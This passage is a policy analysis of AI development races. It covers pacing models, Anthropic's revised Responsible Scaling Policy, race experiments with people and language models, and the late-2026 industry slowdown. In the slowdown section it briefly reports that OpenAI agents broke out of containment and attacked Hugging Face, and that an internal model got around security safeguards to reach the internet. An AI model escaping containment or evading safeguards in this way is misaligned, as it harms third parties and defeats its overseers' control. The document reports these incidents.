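These results cover equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state, meaning each firm's capability and the position of the safety threshold. Firms that also respond to past behaviour can use threats. The simplest threat is to pace until either firm departs from the plan, then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. With the profit formula above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before,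 so threats don't widen the range in which permanent pacing is possible. When the hazard is below that cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, no threat can prevent a permanent race.

Threats can also support other bargains, some of them more dangerous than pacing. If r + λ is less than α and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The firms in the example are too impatient for this, but the possibility shows that cooperation between companies does not necessarily make everyone else safe.

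A threat to race forever also means that one mistake can end cooperation permanently. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness, so that one misread action doesn't lead to escalating distrust. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, companies never misread each other's actions, but real companies often would.

### Hidden models

Companies' internal models are more advanced than the ones they sell. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when that capability earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival sees anything, and it keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too. A longer lag makes secret racing more tempting.

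If the hazard lies between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only up to some maximum lag. The hazard in the example above grows without limit, so this result doesn't cover it, but a constant hazard of 0.9 gives the same payoffs for pacing and racing from the threshold. With that hazard, the payoff from secretly racing is

B(L) = 1/2.4 − e^(−2.4L) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9).

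With no lag, cheating yields 0.345, well below the 0.40 from pacing. It yields 0.40 when the lag, L, is about 0.61, and at any longer lag cheating is more profitable than pacing. The 0.61 is calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula and does not appear in their paper. At that lag, if there has been no disaster by the time the rival's response reaches the market, the cheating developer is earning about 84 percent more than it would have by pacing.

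The maximum lag is very sensitive to the hazard. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6, and at a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can survive any lag. These lags can't be converted into months, because one unit of time is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. The direction of the result is clearer than its size. Where pacing is fragile, firms need to see inside each other's laboratories quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access to a developer's systems, could shorten the lag.

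They also assume, rather generously, that a hidden model is harmless until its release.

### When information helps

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder. These results are compatible because information plays a different role in each model.

In the Armstrong model, capability is a matter of chance and each team chooses only once. Information can therefore give a team a reason to gamble, but it can't reveal cheating in time for anyone to respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capability depends on the firms' own choices, and information shows whether a rival has cheated by going too fast. A firm gains less by cheating because its rivals can respond. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned a process that unfolds over time as a possible refinement of their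 model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the single choice.

A real disclosure would often reveal both a rival's speed and its position. A report that a rival has not sped up, for example, may also show that it is only slightly behind. The pacing model seems to fit companies that can watch each other for years, while the Armstrong model better fits the last stage of a race, when there is no time left to respond.

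Even when firms can respond, faster information doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival finds out after a random delay. If both firms are certain to be rational and see each other's decisions immediately, they stop at or before a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. If the delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

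Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that would never stop. In their worked example, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If firms take more than roughly 2.3 time units on average to notice that a rival has stopped, two rational firms can still agree to stop together, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, that agreement fails because a firm loses little by waiting to see whether its rival really stops. Below about 0.6, a firm can risk stopping first because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where trust is low, by encouraging each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

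### What the pacing model leaves out

The pacing model has only two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument for stopping under perfect observation applies to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows all the others will see it. If observation is delayed, a larger group would probably find it harder to keep cooperating, since one firm that hid its racing well could push the frontier past the safety threshold for everyone.

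Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes laboratory games in which players pay from their own funds to keep their group from crossing a threshold that would cost them all heavily. Groups coordinate well when they know where the threshold is, but coordination collapses when they don't, although people still cooperate more than they do with no threshold at all. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* discusses work by Barrett and Dannenberg, who say this uncertainty turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

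Uncertainty may be less damaging if firms can observe and respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, disaster strikes as if the technology had crossed an unknown threshold, yet rational firms that see each other clearly still stop. But those firms agree on the odds of disaster, and AI companies may not. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that thinks the risk is small sees less harm in cheating, so its more cautious rivals have less reason to trust it.

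Finally, the model assumes that safety advances at a rate, g, that the firms can't change. In practice, firms can fund safety research, and faster safety progress would make pacing easier to sustain. But each firm would also be tempted to free-ride on the others' research, a temptation the model leaves out.

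## Does one developer's restraint help its rivals or change them?

Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic said it would pause if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. This was unilateral restraint, in which a company slows down or adds safeguards without any promise that its rivals will do the same.

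In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, citing a collective action problem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

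### The case that a pause backfires

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it, in a personal capacity, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He starts with the old promise, which people generally took to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its more advanced models from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought such models could well arrive within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by slowing down almost as much.

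Some companies not far behind the leaders, he argues, would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He therefore denies that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player prefers joint restraint to a joint race. A company that sees little danger may not have that preference. American companies and policymakers similarly fear losing the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

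A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because a company may be unable to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. A company that pauses during this period, which he calls the grey zone, may seem to be raising a false alarm. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

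Karnofsky also thinks the promise put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds would have meant a very damaging pause for the company, so staff had a strong incentive to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself.

Williams and Freund reviewed the change for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). They agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Karnofsky doesn't rule out such a pause, but he opposes promising one in advance.

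### When caution raises the risk

The Armstrong model can be used to test whether one developer's restraint can make everyone less safe. The figures below are calculated from that model and don't appear in the original paper. They assume two teams, full enmity (e = 1), µ = 1 and no information about capabilities. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5.

Suppose one team commits to full safety. If its safety level is d higher than its rival's, it wins only when its capability is more than d higher, which happens with probability (1 − d)²/2.

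| Careful team's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster | Careful team's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 (no response) | 43.75% | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.82 (best response) | 12% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 72.7% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.2 (no response) | 78.4% | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Restraint raises the risk of disaster if the rival's safety level is fixed at 0.2. The careful team wins only 2 percent of the time, and the rival's system causes a disaster in 80 percent of the races the rival wins. If the rival's safety level is fixed at 0.5, restraint lowers the risk, because the rival's system is no more dangerous than the careful team's used to be, and the races the careful team still wins are now safe. But the careful team's payoff halves, while its rival's rises by three-quarters. Restraint starts to lower the risk when the rival's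 safety level is above about 0.38.

In the third row, the rival sees and believes the commitment, and expects to win most of the time without taking many shortcuts. The main threat to its prize is now its own carelessness, so it raises its safety to about 0.82. Both teams end up better off than they were at 0.5.

The rival gains most from the other team's restraint in every case, but whether the risk rises depends on how careless and how responsive the rival is. A rival that stays at 0.2 earns 0.20 when it could earn 0.54. It would do this only if it underestimated the danger or didn't notice or believe the commitment. The companies Karnofsky describes, which would treat a pause as an opportunity, might be like this.

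How far the careful team goes also matters. If a rival stays at a safety level of 0.2, total risk is lowest when the careful team chooses about 0.53. Above that level, the team's greater chance of losing the race outweighs the added safety of its own system. The backfire disappears if precautions reduce a team's chance of winning by less. With µ = 2, which gives capability more weight, moving from 0.5 to full safety against the same rival lowers the risk from about 69 to 66 percent. The argument against unilateral restraint is therefore strongest for a full stop in a close race with a reckless rival, and much weaker for moderate precautions.

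### Promises that depend on rivals

If the effect of restraint depends on the rival, a company might reasonably make its promises depend on the rival too. A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise of safeguards that binds the company only if, or only as long as, its rivals meet a comparable standard.

Anthropic's new policy separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, its own plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work and systematic checks of Claude's behaviour. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, which it doesn't promise to meet alone. Under that standard, developers should make a strong argument that even a group backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal a model to make a catastrophe significantly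 more likely.

Appendix A of the policy adds three promises that depend on competitors. Their wording is the same in version 3.0 and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest version. When Zinner checked the company's policy page in November for *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the latest dated entry was a risk report from August.

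| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
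| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

In *Dive Into The Details*, a close reading of version 3.0, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that failing to match its competitors won't make Anthropic delay. That is true of the third promise but not of the second. The first two promises, both to delay, leave a bigger gap between them. A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic cancels both, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. This follows from the backfire argument, but it makes the promises weakest when the industry is most dangerous.

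Since April, the policy has also included a line that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. That isn't a promise, but Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, so a lot depends on who decides when a model qualifies. One test is whether AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is about to, plausibly in large part because of automated research. On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". It hasn't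 announced that either promise now applies.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had already thought it plausible that the models of July 2026 were past the threshold. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. Rivals can't easily rely on a promise to delay when even people with access to the data disagree about whether it has taken effect.

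### What the old promise was worth

The earlier versions were also conditional. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to regulate.

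OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

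OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old ones start from a high standard and allow a company to lower it when rivals are careless. Version 3.0 starts from a lower standard, which Anthropic raises when its rivals are careful or far behind. This reversal, which Williams and Freund point out, matters for cooperation because a rival could previously expect Anthropic to be careful by default, but must now first show that it is careful itself or fall well behind.

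Many people had understood the old policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. *A Matter of Trust* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects his and other complaints. In an earlier exchange, a critic objected that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read it. Hubinger has since said he was describing what the policy required at the time, not promising that it would never change.

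Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects that the policy had won Anthropic goodwill as a firm commitment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but points out that it always had the right to revise the policy.

I think the critics have the stronger argument, because a promise that a company can rewrite does little to bind it. In the calculation above, restraint benefited the careful team only when its rival believed it. But once the rival has moved to 0.82, the careful team can raise its payoff from 0.33 to about 0.43 by quietly cutting its safety to about 0.70, which would raise the risk of disaster back to about 26 percent. A rival that foresees this has less reason to respond to the promise.

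### Pulling rivals up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a careful company can change its rivals without a binding promise. He calls this the "race to the top", in which a company's good safety practices put pressure on its rivals to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes several ways this can happen. Other companies can adopt safety methods that the careful company publishes. Its example shows that responsible practices are possible, and its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. Its reputation attracts employees and sometimes customers, which gives rivals a reason to copy it.

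Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

When a developer publishes a safety technique, rivals can copy it without paying for the research. This free-riding makes everyone safer, and the careful company needn't give up its lead. Recruits and customers who prefer careful companies change rivals' incentives by putting careless developers at a disadvantage. If that disadvantage is large enough, it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

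### Did rivals follow?

Anthropic's safety policy may have led rivals to adopt their own. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed its policy and credited it with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to develop theirs.

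The timing is consistent with Anthropic having caused the others to act, but doesn't prove it. Karnofsky says that he and METR developed and pitched the idea of such policies in 2023, so the companies may have been responding to the same campaign. Governments were also pressing them, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic probably made such policies easier to promote by showing that a leading developer could operate under one, but it is hard to say how many of the frameworks would have appeared anyway.

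The evidence that restraint changes rivals would be more convincing if a rival had adopted an expensive practice soon after losing recruits over it, but not others that nobody had pressed it about. Amodei's account suggests this may have happened, but he names neither the practices nor the companies. A published framework is fairly cheap to copy. Even Anthropic's promise to adopt a competitor's better safeguards covers only those it could match at similar or lower cost.

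The influence on law is easier to trace. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky has found that governments are much more willing to require what developers already do than what nobody has tried. Influencing law may be the most important way a careful company affects its rivals, because laws also apply to companies that don't care about its example. But Karnofsky doesn't think any government has yet come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

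If companies copy Anthropic when it raises its standards, they may also copy it when it lowers them. Williams and Freund worry that others will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced alongside it. Karnofsky replies that a company that made such commitments only to look good would abandon them as soon as they became burdensome. He also thinks Anthropic would have sent a worse signal by waiting until the last moment to change its policy.

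### The cost of staying in front

Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in his strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission.

Some critics think Anthropic has already chosen speed over restraint. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. By April 2026, Mowshowitz considered its models "very clearly the frontier".

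Under the Armstrong model, a careful, well-meaning company can make the race more dangerous if it catches up with a less careful leader but doesn't pull well ahead. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Catching up therefore leaves the leader less room for precautions, while a large lead would give the careful company room for its own.

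A race to the top may also fail to make AI safe enough. Mowshowitz objects that nothing in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy necessarily prevents the release of an unsafe model, and expects Anthropic to justify almost any risk by pointing to worse companies. But if Anthropic goes ahead with dangerous models largely because its rivals' models are dangerous too, the policy requires it to explain the comparison in a public report and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They can still approve a model that is safer than its rivals but unsafe. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing the risks of automated AI research, but says in the policy that it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

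## What experiments and the slowdown of late 2026 show

The views described so far differ on whether rivals respond to restraint by holding back too, whether anyone can check that a company is holding back, and whether developers outside an agreement would undo it. Researchers have put people and language models into a simulated AI race, and in late 2026 the leading companies tried to slow down AI development.

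### A simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran one of two competing companies. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Their choices also earned them points worth 2 pence each. If both chose safe development, they got 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe development, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player got 0.6.

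The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. Only winners and tied players risked losing everything. The probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on their group, if they had played unsafe in every round, and half that if they had played unsafe in half the rounds.

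| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play safe | Expected points each if both always play unsafe | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

The expected points follow from the rules of the game and don't appear in the paper. At a maximum risk of 10 percent there was no collective action problem, because both players did slightly better by always playing unsafe. At the higher levels they did much better if both played safe, but each could still gain by getting slightly ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who made one unsafe move against a rival who made none averaged about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe.

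People didn't play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting their data that they would. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. Unsafe play was more common at 10 percent, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group later, and far more of its members came from South Africa. In regressions that control for nationality and other traits, the difference isn't statistically significant.

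The rival's last move better predicted a player's choice. The odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, depending on the regression, which suggests that players matched their rival's restraint or recklessness. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds ratio is only about 1.3 and falls just short of significance.

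The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who lagged chose the unsafe option more often than players who led. After a round in which both had played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one regression (p = 0.048) and about a quarter in another (p = 0.113, too weak to rule out chance). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The higher rate of unsafe choices among lagging players does fit the Armstrong model, in which weak teams skimp most on safety.

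Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. As with people, the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next move was its rival's last one. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs in the table.

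Small changes to the instructions could outweigh these differences. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested how well one older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

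We can therefore learn very little about companies from the language models' results, and only somewhat more from the human results. The human players were strangers competing for about £2, and they saw each other's choices after every round. Companies see far less of what their rivals do, which should make it harder to match each other's choices. A reckless player in the game could hurt only itself, so the only reason to fear a rival's carelessness was that the rival might win. The risk of a shared disaster would give companies a further reason to hold back, but also a chance to free-ride on their rivals' caution.

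### The slowdown, September to December

The slowdown of late 2026 began with accidents. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After this and other incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. By September 2, Fortune (2026) had reported training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, which some people in the industry credited to the letter.

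On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, so that safety work could keep up with AI capabilities. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed work. These statements committed nobody to a date or a speed.

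The essay's one promise was that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, whatever its rivals did. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This was the clearest case that autumn of one company's action leading a rival to make a similar promise, though giving evaluators access is a much smaller concession than slowing down.

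OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). This may be the pause that Fortune had already reported. OpenAI was responding to its own security failure, so the delay is weak evidence that companies hold back when a rival does.

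On September 29, companies made further voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Amodei says the steps advocated in the accord were similar to his proposal for evaluators.

On November 30 Anthropic announced a more expensive step, delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment and related projects (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Unlike OpenAI in September, Anthropic said it wasn't reacting to any particular incident.

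Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

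Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied the same day with an essay. It proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but not a matching delay by OpenAI. After only a few days, it is too early to tell whether OpenAI or anyone else will use Anthropic's pause to get ahead.

Companies might hesitate to slow down partly because of how investors would react. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September statements and expects market pressure to work against a slowdown. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay. This is weak evidence, since it covers one day's trading in a newly listed company, but shareholders did not appear to punish the decision.

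Martin also thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In the terms used here, that is closer to an assurance game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of the other's restraint even with that assurance.

### Checking from the inside

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can break down if rivals take too long to discover that a developer is secretly racing. Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that they check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. They would have much the same access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors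 whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff to estimate how fast the company was moving. A pacing agreement would need estimates like this, and a rival could hardly work them out from published models alone. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) thinks the comparison with banks works against Amodei. Supervisors sit in banks because the government requires it, and the threat of very large fines gives them power. Without government backing, Karpf expects the industry to capture its monitors. Evaluators paid a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and matching those salaries would mean taking money from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares such monitors to Arthur Andersen, the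 accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

The point about independence is hard to answer, but the one about penalties is less decisive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep to the pace without fines as long as their rivals see what they are doing and would respond. Evaluators without legal powers could therefore be useful if rivals received their findings quickly and trusted them. A report that stays inside the company would not help companies cooperate, and rivals are unlikely to trust an evaluator whom the company can dismiss.

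Amodei doesn't want the arrangement to stay voluntary either. In his September essay, he called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies. In the November one, he proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Karpf replied, before the November essay appeared, that Amodei favours only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to adopt tests the company already runs.

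### Developers outside the agreement

Even if American companies kept to a slowdown perfectly, it would not include their Chinese competitors. Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers without falling behind. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If all the American companies delayed by six weeks and Chinese ones kept going, the delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

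*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a study for the research organisation Forethought, argues that a lead measured in months understates the American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research, extra computing power increasingly means extra researchers and more experiments at once, so pacing may slow the country little or not at all overall. Parrack considers how this could go wrong, for instance if China pooled its computing power and American companies couldn't, or if export controls on chips failed.

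David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued on September 12 that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

Anthropic's delay in November partly meets the challenge. But the challenge is a poor test of sincerity, because a company that wants everyone to slow down may still race if it expects its rivals to race.

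### What competition law allows

A company in the United States may generally slow down on its own or follow a rival that has done so, but agreeing with the rival to slow down could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts could see a pact to delay better products as a pact to restrict output, which they usually condemn without weighing its benefits. When they do weigh benefits, they mainly consider benefits to competition. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work, but the Supreme Court refused to let the society ban it.

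Sharing safety research or agreeing on how to test a model is probably much easier to defend than agreeing on when to train one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors the open question of whether an agreed slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

Within ten days of Amodei's first essay, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally coordinating to slow AI development and possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Executives who praise the same essay on the same day haven't necessarily agreed to anything, but the suit shows that even public statements of support carry some legal risk.

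Amodei describes some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse". Altman has said that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before working on safety.

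Critics charge that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect them from competition. How well this charge fits depends on what the companies agree to. Expensive tests and audits burden small developers most, and a cap on everyone's speed would stop followers from catching up. But if only the leaders slow down, their lead shrinks. The objection that a slowdown protects the leaders therefore conflicts with the objection that it helps Chinese developers catch up. Both objections can hold only if the slowdown binds American followers but not Chinese ones.

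Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. It could also supply the penalties Karpf wants. Amodei's November proposal would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Congress could impose this limit on every developer in the United States, including those that never endorsed pacing, but not on developers in China.
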